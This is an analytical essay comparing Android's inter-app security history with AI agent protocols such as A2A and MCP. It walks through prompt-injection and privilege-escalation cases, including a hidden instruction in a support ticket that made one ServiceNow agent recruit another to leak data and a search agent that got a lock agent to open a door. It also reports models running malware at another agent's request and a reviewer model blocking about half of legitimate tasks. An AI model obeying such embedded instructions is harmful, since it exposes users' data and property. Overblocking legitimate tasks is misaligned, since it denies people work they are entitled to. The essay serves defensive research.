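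In another test, Zhang and colleagues used an app that waited for WeChat to open and then covered it with a fake login screen. All five frameworks entered the user's password on the fake screen in every trial. The agents had opened the right app but could not tell that the screen now belonged to a different one. For this attack to work, the user must first give the malicious app access to Android's accessibility service, a powerful feature for people with disabilities.

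### Naming the recipient

Android delivers an explicit intent only to the component it names, so other components can't compete to receive it. Chin and colleagues advised developers to use explicit intents for all messages within an app and, where possible, for private data sent to other apps. But the sender has to know the recipient in advance, so a contacts app that names one map app can't open another that the user prefers.

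Android 5.0 enforced this advice for connections to services. Android did not extend the rule to activities, because users still need to choose between apps.

Agent developers can also fix the recipient in advance by giving the client the other agent's card or its address. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* recommends this for private agents and closely connected systems. Because the client doesn't choose among agents, an agent can't win a task by falsely claiming competence. But the developer has to update the client whenever a card changes, and the method doesn't suit an agent that looks for help in the middle of a task. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft for internet standards, treats such searches as part of discovery too.

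A fixed address also doesn't stop prompt injection. If the client downloads the card again for each task and gives its text to a model, whoever controls the card can add instructions later. A developer can avoid this by storing a reviewed copy of the card, or by keeping the card's descriptions out of the model's context once the code sets the choice of recipient.

A2A has no counterpart to Android's rule for services. Clients may use any of the three ways to find a card, and there is no operating system between the two agents to reject an open-ended choice of recipient. Each developer therefore decides whether to name a specific recipient, as on Android in 2011.

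### Verified links

A name helps only if the sender can confirm that it belongs to the right software, as the package name test showed. Android 6 introduced verified links for this purpose. A website publishes a file listing the apps allowed to open its links and their developers' signing certificates. Android checks this file, so an imitation app from another developer can't claim to be the website's official app.

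This protection applies to ordinary web links, but Wu and colleagues intercepted links that began with a scheme the app had made up instead of "https". Android doesn't verify such links, even if they contain a web domain, as Meituan's did, so any app can register to open them. The commercial agents could reduce the risk by using verified web links where an app supports them, or by checking an app's certificate before opening it.

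The fixed path for agent cards offers something similar. If a client downloads a card from a mapping company's domain over an encrypted connection and checks the server's certificate, it can verify that the card came from whoever controls that domain. This helps when the client is looking for a particular company's agent, but if it is searching for any agent that can plan a route, an attacker can register a new domain and publish a false card there.

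### What a signed agent card proves

A digital signature protects a card even if the client gets it from somewhere else, such as a registry. The publisher leaves out the signature field, converts the card to a standard form with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and signs that text with a private key. The client rebuilds the same text from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the agent's address since the card was signed, the check fails.

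A2A 1.0 specifies these steps in detail but doesn't require publishers to sign their cards:

| Step | Status in the A2A specification |
|---|---|
| The server makes an agent card available | Required |
| Client and server encrypt their connection | Required in production |
| The server authenticates each request under its declared rules | Required |
| The client checks the server's certificate | Recommended |
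| The publisher signs the card | Optional |
| The client verifies a signature before it trusts the card | Recommended |

A client can therefore follow every mandatory rule and still send private data to an agent it selected from an unsigned card. In the agent framework AG2, developers must switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a shortened card with five fields, none of which holds a signature. Because signed cards are optional, they do not yet protect every agent in the way that Android's rule for services protects every app.

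Even a valid signature doesn't prove that a card came from the company it names. The signature can include a web address where the client can download the public key. An impostor could sign a false card with their own key and link to that key, and the signature would pass the check. The client needs a record beforehand of which key belongs to the company it trusts. Ghumare similarly advises developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

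Once the client knows who owns the signing key, the signature shows who approved the card's text, but not whether the text is true. A signature would stop shadowing, because the attacker can't change the address in a trusted company's card without invalidating the signature. But the owner of RogueAgent could still sign a card claiming that the agent is good at everything, and the owner of a malicious hotel agent could sign a card with hidden instructions. If an attacker takes over an honest company's agent, the signature helps only if the signing key is stored somewhere the attacker can't reach.

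The agent may also differ from its card. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points out that nothing inherently ties the information on a card to the running software. A company could sign an accurate card and later replace the agent with a different one at the same address.

Android's app signatures have the same limit. Each app's signature lets Android recognise updates and other apps from the same developer, but a dishonest developer can sign a malicious app.

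### Curated registries

A registry can offer more protection than a signature if its operator checks agents before listing them. An orchestrator that searches only an approved list won't find a card that a stranger published on a new domain. In LevelBlue's scenario, these checks would make it harder for an attacker to add a malicious agent, but would not stop them from taking over one already listed.

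A2A defines no standard registry or way to search one, so Ghumare expects organisations with many agents to build or buy their own. Google offers one called Agent Registry, and Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* lists the viewer permission that a client needs to find agents there. To keep out false cards, an operator also has to control who can add or change an entry.

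The registry operator can't rely on the descriptions either. Chin and colleagues mention an Android app called SMS Message Spy Pro that posed as a tip calculator and forwarded the user's text messages to a third party. An analyst could discover this by examining the app's code, which was on the phone. An A2A agent usually runs on its owner's server. The operator can send it test requests and check the answers, but can't see where else it sends the data unless the owner grants access to the server.

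## Entry points left open and callers not identified

Explicit intents protect senders from interception, but an attacker can also use one to target a specific component in another app. In what Chin and colleagues call intent spoofing, a malicious app sends an intent to an exported component whose developer did not expect messages from that app. If the component acts on the intent without checking where it came from, the attacker can trigger whatever the component does.

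Agents and their tools also have entry points. An agent may accept work from every other agent in its group, and an MCP server may run its tools for any program that can connect to it. Since 2011, Google has moved much of the work of closing apps' entry points from developers to Android itself, but the people who build and configure agent systems are still mostly responsible for closing theirs.

### What a forged intent can do

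Broadcast receivers often pass commands on to other components in the same app, so a forged broadcast can affect those components too. IMDb Mobile, an app for looking up films, used public broadcasts to update its own showtimes screen. Any app could send the same broadcasts and make the screen display a false error message. Nationwide Bus, the Korean app whose broadcasts revealed the user's rough location, also accepted bus data from any app, so an attacker could put fake stations and arrival times on its map.

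Opening another app's activity is usually just a nuisance, since the user sees an unexpected screen. It is more serious if the activity changes stored data as it opens or returns private information to the app that opened it. A malicious app could also mislead the user with a "Settings" button that opens a different app's settings, which the user might change without noticing the switch.

Services tend to depend more on the data in an intent than activities do, and an app that connects to a service can often call many of its functions. This gives an attacker more chances to corrupt or extract data. But in the apps that Chin and colleagues reviewed by hand, nearly all the vulnerabilities to forged intents were in broadcast receivers.

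### Why adding a filter opened a component

In 2011, adding a filter to a component exported it, so every other app on the device could send it messages. This happened even if the developer had added the filter only for messages within the app, as developers commonly did when they used made-up action names as addresses.

Other phone systems of the time avoided this mistake. According to Chin and colleagues, iPhone apps used one kind of message for public functions and others internally, so a developer was unlikely to expose an internal function by accident. On Windows Phone 7, third-party apps could not receive messages from other apps.

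The researchers recommended that Android also separate internal messages from external ones and give components three levels of access: internal, open only to the system, and open to other apps. This would have helped only future apps, so they proposed a narrower rule for existing ones. Under that rule, a filter alone would export a component only in certain cases, such as when the filter accepted a particular type of data or one of Android's standard actions.

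This rule would have removed five of the 15 vulnerabilities to forged intents, and it did not break any of the 20 apps. It would not have helped ICE, the emergency app with receivers that listened for system announcements, because filters for those announcements would still have exported the receivers.

### Android's later changes

Google changed the rules one component type at a time. Most of the changes apply only to apps that target a given Android version, meaning the developer has declared the app ready for it.

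| Android version | Change | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Android closes content providers unless the developer opens them | Apps that target 4.2 or higher |
| 12 | Developers must state whether a component with a filter is exported | Apps that target 12 or higher |
| 14 | Developers must also state this for most receivers that an app registers while running | Apps that target 14 or higher |
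| 14 | Implicit intents reach only exported components | Apps that target 14 or higher |
| 16 | Explicit intents from other apps must match the component's filter | Apps whose developers opt in |

The rule in Android 12 came ten years after the study. NowSecure (2021), a mobile security company, listed it among that version's security updates. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, it covers activities, services and broadcast receivers. If the developer leaves out the declaration, newer versions of Google's development software will not build the app. Older versions may build it, but it cannot be installed on the device. Google advises developers to export the app's opening screen and close most other components that have filters.

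Chin and colleagues proposed that Android infer from a component's filter whether the developer meant to open it to other apps. Android 12 instead requires the developer to decide, so adding a filter no longer makes a component public without the developer noticing. But a developer can still open a component that should be closed, and apps that target older versions keep the old default.

The rule did not cover receivers that an app registers while it runs, because these do not appear in the manifest. According to Android Developers, Android 13 introduced settings for marking such a receiver as open or closed, and Android 14 made the choice compulsory except for receivers that listen only for system broadcasts.

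Android 14 also addressed implicit intents that developers use within their own apps. Chin and colleagues had suggested delivering these to the app's own components first, which would have fixed existing apps without any work by their developers. Google chose a stricter rule, under which Android does not deliver an app's implicit intents to the app's own closed activities. The app gets an error if no other activity can handle the intent. To reach a closed activity, the developer has to name it in the intent or deliberately open it. This breaks some old code when its developer updates the target version, but makes the mistake easier to find in testing.

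Android 16 could have prevented the attack on ICE, which used an explicit intent to bypass the receivers' filters. Android Developers describes stricter matching that requires an intent from another app to match the filter of the component it names. ICE's filter required an action that only the system may send, so a forged intent would not match.

This protection works only if the receiving app's developer turns it on. Google plans to make it the default eventually, but the Android 17 edition of Android Developers' *Behavior changes* does not list that change for apps that target that version. Apps like ICE now also have a simpler solution, because the access rules described by Android Developers let a receiver for system announcements stay closed to other apps and still receive those announcements.

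### Components that have to stay open

Some components have to accept messages from other apps, and their developers need a way to limit which apps can send them. Chin and colleagues advise developers to keep critical actions out of these components and to split any component that handles both internal and external requests. If only a few trusted apps need access, the developer can require a signature permission, which Android checks before it delivers the message.

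Developers can also write their own checks, but these are easier to get wrong. InfoQ (2025) describes two mistakes: not handling an empty result when the code looks up which activity called it, and ignoring the result of a permission check. In both cases, the code continues as if the caller had passed the check.

An attacker may also reach a closed component through an open one. A closed component accepts intents from its own app, so an attacker who can make an exported component launch an intent of their choosing can reach the closed components too. This is called intent redirection. Android 16 protects against it by default, although developers can turn the protection off for an intent launch. In agent systems, an attacker can similarly go through an accessible part to reach a more powerful one.

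### How one Now Assist agent recruited another

Now Assist is a set of AI features from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, described how an attacker could use one Now Assist agent to recruit a more powerful one.

Now Assist agents can work together without a developer placing them in the same workflow. If an agent cannot finish a task alone, an orchestrator searches for another agent that can help. It considers only agents that are in the same team and marked as discoverable. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents into a team when a company deployed them to the same chat assistant, and marked each agent as discoverable when the company published it. Both language models that customers could select supported agent discovery.

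These defaults had the same effect as an intent filter on Android in 2011. When a company published an agent for its employees, it also opened the agent to requests from other agents. According to AppOmni, many administrators did not know that the agents could find each other.

Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of security research for such software, tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use either agent. Costello created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket with hidden instructions in its description.

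When the administrator asked the first agent to process this ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited the second. The second agent copied the text of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker's account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

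Costello does not report how many attempts failed, and AppOmni sells a product that detects this kind of attack. However, ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour. It told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, ServiceNow did not plan to change the product. Costello agreed that the agents' actions were "expected behavior" under the default settings, but he considered that part of the problem.

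Android's history suggests that better documentation will help only a little, because even the security-conscious developers of the financial apps in the 2011 study made mistakes with intents. Google eventually made developers choose whether to open a component. The equivalent for Now Assist would be to keep each new agent closed to other agents until an administrator opens it, but ServiceNow left its agents open by default.

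To reduce the risk, AppOmni recommends that administrators put agents with different jobs in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one that changes records. It also recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool, since the attack works only if the tools run without approval. ServiceNow has a setting that can override these approvals, but it is off by default.

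A list of permitted callers would not have stopped the attack. According to the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, ServiceNow's customers can set who may discover or invoke an agent. Costello had already restricted his agents to an administrator, but it was the administrator who started the task, and by default the agents ran with the administrator's permissions. The attacker only wrote the ticket and never called an agent, so there was no unauthorised caller to reject.

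### MCP servers that don't distinguish between callers

Many MCP servers lack even a basic check of who is calling. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* calls the resulting problem caller identity confusion: a user authorises a server to act, and the server then acts on that authorisation for someone else. The researchers distinguish three ways in which servers handle authorisation:

- **No check:** The server runs every tool call it receives.
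- **One check for everyone:** The server obtains authorisation once, stores it, and uses it for all later calls.
- **A check for each caller:** The server ties the authorisation to a particular caller, and a new caller has to obtain its own.

Only the last of these keeps callers separate. The study describes servers that log in to the messaging service Slack at startup with a powerful credential and use that login for every tool call. Anyone who can connect to such a server could read or post messages through the account without obtaining the credential. These requests look legitimate to Slack because they use a valid login.

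In a conventional web service, the user's app normally sends proof of identity with each request. An agent's tool calls instead come from a model, often one run by another company, and developers cannot rely on it to pass on the user's identity. Many therefore ask the user to authorise the server once, then store and reuse that authorisation.

MCP allows this and does not specify which callers a stored authorisation should cover. The researchers therefore blame the servers' developers rather than the protocol. But Android app developers in 2011 could also have closed their components, and accidental exposure was still common. A protocol that leaves this decision to thousands of developers will probably lead to similar exposure, even if its specification has no flaws.

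### How the checker works

The researchers built a tool called MCPAuthChecker to find servers with this problem. It works in three phases:

1. It finds the tools that a server offers and the code that runs when a client calls each one. This is harder than finding an Android app's components, because no manifest lists the entry points.
2. It follows the code from each tool to sensitive operations, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service. Along the way, it looks for authorisation checks. It records whether the server makes them at startup or for each call, and whether they depend on the caller.
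3. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, the tool runs the server and sends it a test call. If the call succeeds without an authorisation error, the stored authorisation was enough.

The last phase is necessary because code can contain a check that does not protect anything. For example, a server might check that someone has logged in before it reads a file, but not that the login belongs to the caller requesting the file.

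The tool's success rate of over 90% in recognising authorisation checks comes from a comparison with a manual review of 100 server projects. Its false positive rates for this step were below 5%. When it misses a real check, it may count a safe server as insecure, which could make the problem look somewhat more common than it is.

### How many servers had the problem

The researchers ran the checker on 6,137 MCP servers from public code repositories. In 2,846 of them, or 46.4%, authorisation was missing, cached or reused across calls. The paper's breakdown by category covers only about 5,400 servers, of which the same 2,846 make up 53%. Adding up its categories gives these totals:

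| Weakness | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, with a cached result | 242 |
| Checks during operation that rely on stored state or may not cover every call | 1,639 |

Some servers have more than one weakness, so the totals add up to more than 2,846. The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it includes servers that check authorisation but may do so inconsistently.

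Popular projects did no better, though there were few of them in the breakdown. Of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, the checker classed only 23 as secure.

The 46.4% figure measures how the servers' code handles authorisation, not how many servers an attacker could take over, because an attacker must also be able to send calls to the server. Some MCP servers run as local processes on the user's computer and exchange messages only with the program that started them. The checker puts a proxy in front of these servers to test them the same way as servers on a network. A server without authorisation checks may be safe enough while it runs locally but become dangerous when someone connects it to a network.

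In a separate review of 87 popular MCP projects, researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Other people had already reported two of these flaws, and the developers of another project had fixed theirs in the latest release. The remaining five were going through private disclosure. Eight of 87 is far below 46.4%, but the two results do not conflict because the review counted only flaws with this one severe consequence.

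*Exposed by Design* confirms, through live tests of servers on the public internet, that attackers can reach some MCP servers. Together, these studies show that Android's caller checks have only partly carried over to MCP. Some MCP servers tie authorisation to a caller, but others run tools without any check, and no central system rejects calls to them.

### How a recipient can identify its caller

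On Android, a sending app cannot change the user ID that the kernel attaches to its messages, and Android checks required permissions outside both apps. This protection does not depend on the recipient's developer writing the check correctly. Agents and tools usually rely on weaker evidence, which an attacker can obtain or imitate more easily:

| What the recipient relies on | What an attacker needs |
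|---|---|
| A user ID attached by the operating system | Control of the trusted app, or a flaw in the system |
| A credential that the caller sends with each request | The credential |
| An authorisation stored in the server | A connection to the server |
| A statement in the message about who sent it | The ability to write the message |

A credential can be good evidence of who is calling if the caller keeps it secret and the server checks it every time. A2A requires servers to authenticate each request, which is stricter than many MCP servers are. But if several agents share a credential, the server cannot tell them apart. A stored authorisation is weaker still, because the attacker does not need to steal anything. Text is the weakest evidence, because a model cannot reliably verify a written claim that a request comes from an administrator.

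*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* recommends that servers create a separate session for each connection, tie it to the client's identity and access token, and check every tool call against it. One client's authorisation would then no longer cover another's calls. The server still has to verify the client's identity first. In the paper's short code example, the server compares a client name passed to it with a stored one, which doesn't prove the client's identity unless another part of the system has verified that name.

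The researchers also suggest running servers in a sandbox that limits which files, commands and network connections they can use. This would reduce the damage from a forged call, but the server would still not know who sent it. Both measures are recommendations, and developers have to add them to each server.

Android's signature permissions have no enforced equivalent in these systems. A signed agent card does not identify the client to the agent that receives the work. Now Assist's teams limit which agents can recruit each other, but an agent's team depended on where a company deployed it, and nobody had to decide that the other members should trust it.

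Signature permissions would not have prevented Costello's attack. Both agents in his test came from ServiceNow, so a rule that accepted requests only from the same developer's agents would have let the first agent recruit the second. The second agent would have identified its caller correctly and still carried out a request that originated in an attacker's ticket.

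## A privileged agent that acts for an unprivileged one

In the Now Assist test, the attacker's account could not read a restricted ticket, so the attacker got an agent with more permissions to read it for them. An Android app that lacks a permission can similarly get an app that has it to act on its behalf. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) measured how many apps made this possible.

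Their definition of this borrowing, permission re-delegation, covers only actions that need a user-granted permission and happen without the user's involvement. In their example, an app with permission to send text messages offers other apps a function called "Notify". A second app, which lacks that permission, calls the function, and the first app sends a text. Android allows this because it checks the permissions of the app that makes the final call, here the first app.

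Users approve permissions for each app separately, so the requester may hold some that the deputy lacks, and the deputy doesn't have to be the more powerful app overall.

### How a deputy ends up acting for the wrong app

Felt and colleagues describe three causes:

- The developer exposes an internal function by accident.
- The developer exposes a function deliberately, but an attacker uses it in a situation the developer did not expect.
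- The developer wants to share only part of the app's authority, which is called attenuation, but sets the limits incorrectly or in a way that conflicts with Android's own rules.

They did not expect developers to solve the problem voluntarily, because most developers are not security experts and the harm falls on the user instead of the deputy.

Each cause has a counterpart in agent systems. ServiceNow's default settings opened agents that administrators may have thought were closed. An agent meant to help its peers can receive a request from a peer under an attacker's influence. And a developer might write a limit on an agent's authority, such as a maximum refund, into its instructions, only for the model to fail to apply it.

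### How many Android apps were at risk

Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in Google's store, and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it requested permissions for sensitive resources and had a service or broadcast receiver that any other app could contact. They focused on these components because they can work in the background without the user seeing anything. They found that 320 of the apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

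An app at risk could still be safe if its code checked the caller's permissions. But only 9% of the 872 apps made such checks, and most of the checks had another purpose, such as protecting a database. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one checked its callers to protect a service or receiver.

To find actual vulnerabilities, the researchers built a tool that searched the core apps for chains of calls from a public entry point to a function that Android protects with a permission. They wrote test attacks for the chains it found. The attacks exploited 15 vulnerabilities in five of the 16 core apps, and none gave the user any visible sign. Ten of the 13 protected functions they reached required a permission at Android's "dangerous" level or higher.

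The phone's Settings app was one of the five. When the user pressed a button to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off, the settings screen sent a message to a receiver in the same app, and the receiver made the change. The receiver accepted the same message from any app, so an app without permission to control these features could have Settings switch them on or off. Another vulnerable app, Desk Clock, let any app request an alarm with no end time. The phone would then ring, vibrate and stay awake until the user shut the clock down.

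The true number was probably higher, since the search tool could not follow some calls and Android's documentation of its permissions was incomplete. The researchers did not look for vulnerabilities in the other 856 apps, so the 37% does not estimate how many apps an attacker could exploit. Google confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. The researchers proposed a general remedy, IPC Inspection, which removes permissions from a deputy after a less privileged app contacts it.

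### The same flaw inside Android

Google's developers made this mistake in the operating system too. Gorski's 2020 dissertation, *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, presents a tool that searches Android's system services for permission re-delegation. The tool found 170 vulnerable paths in Android 8.1, affecting 86 of the services' interfaces.

One of these interfaces could temporarily exempt an app from the phone's power-saving limits. It made no checks of its own before calling a second interface, which required a system-level permission and was therefore closed to ordinary apps. In another case, a comment in the fingerprint service's code showed that developers had compromised security to fix a bug quickly.

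A related tool looked for services that improperly gave apps access to protected files, and found 12 vulnerable interfaces in Android 9. One let any app write anything to protected system logs, and so push out older entries. The problem had therefore persisted for years in code written by the platform's own developers. The count of 12 can't be compared with the 15 vulnerabilities from 2011, because the studies examined different parts of Android with different tools.

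### A formal definition and its limits

*Proof-of-Continuity*, a paper on how authority spreads through computer systems, defines a confused deputy with four conditions. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) calls the requester U and the deputy D, and writes a privilege as (o, r), the right r over an object o. Priv(U) and Priv(D) are the sets of privileges that each holds. There is a confused deputy when:

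1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the requester lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D exercises (o, r).

The Settings app meets all four if o is the phone's Wi-Fi and r is the right to switch it on or off. But a map app also meets them when it handles the harmless request from a contacts app, if the map app marks the user's location and the contacts app lacks the location permission. To identify a real problem, an analyst must also ask whether the action benefits the requester and harms the user. Felt and colleagues' definition rules out many harmless cases by counting only actions in which the user takes no part.

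The fourth condition is harder to check for agents, because any text in the model's context could have prompted the action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal function that would identify which input contained the instruction the agent followed. The paper doesn't claim that anyone can build a perfect version, because developers can only infer which input it was from the neural network's behaviour.

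### An agent that opened the front door

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that closely resembles the Android ones. The demonstration used AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that runs agents much as an operating system runs apps. Users can add agents from other developers, and an agent can broadcast a message to all the others.

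In the test, a home already had an agent that controlled its smart locks. The user then installed a web browser app that came with a search agent, which had a search tool but no access to the locks. Its developer had given it hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search. When the user ran a search, the search agent broadcast this request, and the lock agent unlocked the door.

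Ji and colleagues also got similar results on AutoGen by itself and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents contact each other directly. They found that even an honest search agent could pass on the same request if it retrieved text containing a hidden instruction.

The researchers chose case studies because they had no large benchmark for this kind of attack. Their results show that the attack works on several frameworks, but not how often it would succeed. In the same scenario, their defence, SEAgent, stopped the lock agent from opening the door.

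Ji and colleagues judge an agent's actions by the user's task instead of comparing the requester's and deputy's permissions. They count any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request as a privilege escalation. Unlocking a door is not part of a web search, so the lock agent's action is an escalation. This definition applies even when every agent runs with the user's full permissions, as the Now Assist agents did for the administrator. But that set is rarely available to software in advance, so software can't simply check each action against it.

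### What agent frameworks check by default

Android checks that the deputy holds the required permission. Agent frameworks make a similar check, but its limits matter more there because a model chooses the details of each action.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent can use, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values, such as a refund of a certain amount to a certain account. A framework may also check a call's format, but a call containing an attacker's account number can pass that check.

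Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each tool call against a policy by default. In a test with LangChain and a simulated merchant account, a scripted model output called for the merchant's payouts to be sent to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. A test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

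Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of systems. They work for VotalAI, which sells software that controls what agents may do, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but anyone can check their findings against the public code and specifications. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model so that their tests of the framework's controls wouldn't depend on how a model responded.

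| System | Evidence | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Code review and tests | Runs an available tool with the values the model supplies |
| LlamaIndex | Code review and a test | Same |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Code review | Can limit the types of action, but forwards the amounts and customers the model chooses |
| CrewAI and AutoGen | Code review | No built-in limits on a hijacked agent's use of its tools |
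| MCP | Review of the July 2026 specification | Ties a token to one server, but does not stop an agent from misusing valid access |

The frameworks leave authorisation to the developers who use them, so these are not hidden bugs. Some frameworks offer optional features such as human approval. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks. Still, leaving such checks to developers produced many gaps on Android, and probably will for agents too.

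The damage grows if a main agent passes its own credential to its sub-agents. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated this in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with the main agent's credential could reach all of them, while one with authority only for its own task could reach an average of 1.5. The researchers gave the shared credential access to everything, so the first figure follows from the setup and does not describe a typical company. But whenever agents share a credential, giving it access to more tools increases what all of them can do.

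### Why an agent doesn't need a vulnerable code path

An attack on an Android app needs a path through the app's code to a protected function. Desk Clock's alarm service had code for playing alarms but presumably none for sending texts, so no message could have made it send a text, whatever permissions the app held.

An agent's tools are not separated this way, so the sender only has to get the model to choose one, even if the developer added it for an unrelated job. The sender may also influence the values that the model passes to the tool. The receiver in Settings could do little more than turn a few features on or off, but a payment tool may accept any amount and recipient that the model writes into the call.

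Models also tend to use more powerful tools than they need, even when nobody is attacking them. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how agents choose among their skills, found this across model families and subject areas. For example, some models chose a tool with broad access because it required fewer details, or because a request mentioned several items, even though a narrower tool could have handled them one at a time. An attacker may therefore not need to ask for the most powerful tool by name.

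The number of available tools is growing too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which take actions.

These flaws are also harder to fix in agents. Google could fix the Settings app by changing the code of one receiver. The developer of a lock agent can't delete the path from a message to the unlock tool, because the model creates that path each time it reads a message. The developer has to remove the tool or put a check between it and the model.

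Android attacks are more predictable than attacks on agents, which helps the attacker. Once an attacker finds a path through an app's code, it usually works every time, whereas a model may refuse a request or misunderstand it. An agent with a single narrow tool may also be safer than an app with many exposed functions.

### Why authenticating the sender isn't enough

If the Settings receiver had authenticated its caller, it could have checked whether that app had permission to switch off the Wi-Fi. Authentication without that check wouldn't have helped. As Surapani and colleagues point out, knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to perform the action for a particular person or task.

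Authentication also identifies only the immediate sender. Gorski describes how a system service that calls another on an app's behalf can lose the app's identity. The second service may then correctly identify its caller as a trusted part of Android, even though the request is for the app.

In both the smart-lock attack and the Now Assist test, the recipient could have identified its caller correctly and still acted on an attacker's instruction.

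Surapani and colleagues recommend that developers record both who passed authority to whom and where the content behind a request came from. The second record, called provenance, matters even when an agent has full authority to read an inbox, because anyone can send messages to that inbox.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how much a signature adds. They built a LangGraph system in which one agent researched a task, a second reviewed it and a third carried it out on a database of email records. A supervising program passed the work between them. Of the 60 test tasks, 24 were unsafe.

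In one attack, the researchers replaced the reviewing agent with a compromised program that approved everything. Without further checks, the system carried out every unsafe task. The researchers then required each approval to carry a signed, single-use token valid for only one task. This made no difference because the compromised reviewer had the signing key and could produce valid tokens. A separate check of each action against a fixed policy blocked all the unsafe tasks, even without the signed tokens.

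This comparison ran the 60 tasks only once. It also gave the attacker the key, so it did not test how well signatures stop an attacker who lacks it. A signature could prevent an outsider from forging or reusing an approval, but it can't show that the agent holding the key should have approved the action. The fixed policy could show this only as well as its rules allowed, and the same researchers had written both the rules and the tasks.

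### Whether better models will refuse

An Android component can detect a suspicious request only if its developer has written a check for it, while a model can, at least in principle, detect one without such a check. If models reliably refused improper requests, agents could be safer deputies than apps.

In early tests, some models carried out requests from other agents that they had refused from other sources. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would run malicious software on the computer they controlled. Seventeen did when the instruction came directly in a prompt, 15 when it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, and all 18 when another agent made the request. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a newer model, which refused a request that it read in a file but carried it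 out when another agent delegated it.

One explanation, from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. To a sub-agent, the orchestrator's message looks like a request from a user.

Models have improved since the 2025 tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it works as an agent, including requests to help commit fraud. These gains should make the cruder attacks less effective. They may be smaller for requests from other agents, which models found hardest to resist in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests.

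A model's resistance also depends on how an attack reaches it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. VentureBeat describes a larger difference in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026:

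| Setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | None | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface | None | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | None | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure of 78.6% suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently. But an attacker who can send an agent many messages is much more likely to succeed than a test with one attempt would suggest.

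Not everyone uses the best model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the attacker presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time, and the 12 cheaper models did so 60.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, always did. Mellafe Zuvic infers that companies with heavy agent traffic will often choose cheaper models, but has no data on which models they use. The test used one author's set of single-message attacks and measured attempts in a sandbox, not real damage.

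The wording of a request also made a large difference. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the unauthorised action in 2.7% of trials when the attacker asked for it crudely, and in 45.9% when the attacker described it as part of the task. A test with only crude requests would have made this model look nearly safe.

A model that can't distinguish improper requests from legitimate ones may refuse both. In another part of Safin and colleagues' study, the reviewing agent was a real model, Gemma 4, and read documents containing forged approvals. It never approved an unsafe task, but it blocked between 49% and 59% of the legitimate ones, apparently because the forged approvals led it to treat everything as suspect. When a separate call to the same model removed the forged claims before the review, the share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the reviewer approved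 4.2% of the unsafe tasks. The fixed policy stopped those before they could do any harm.

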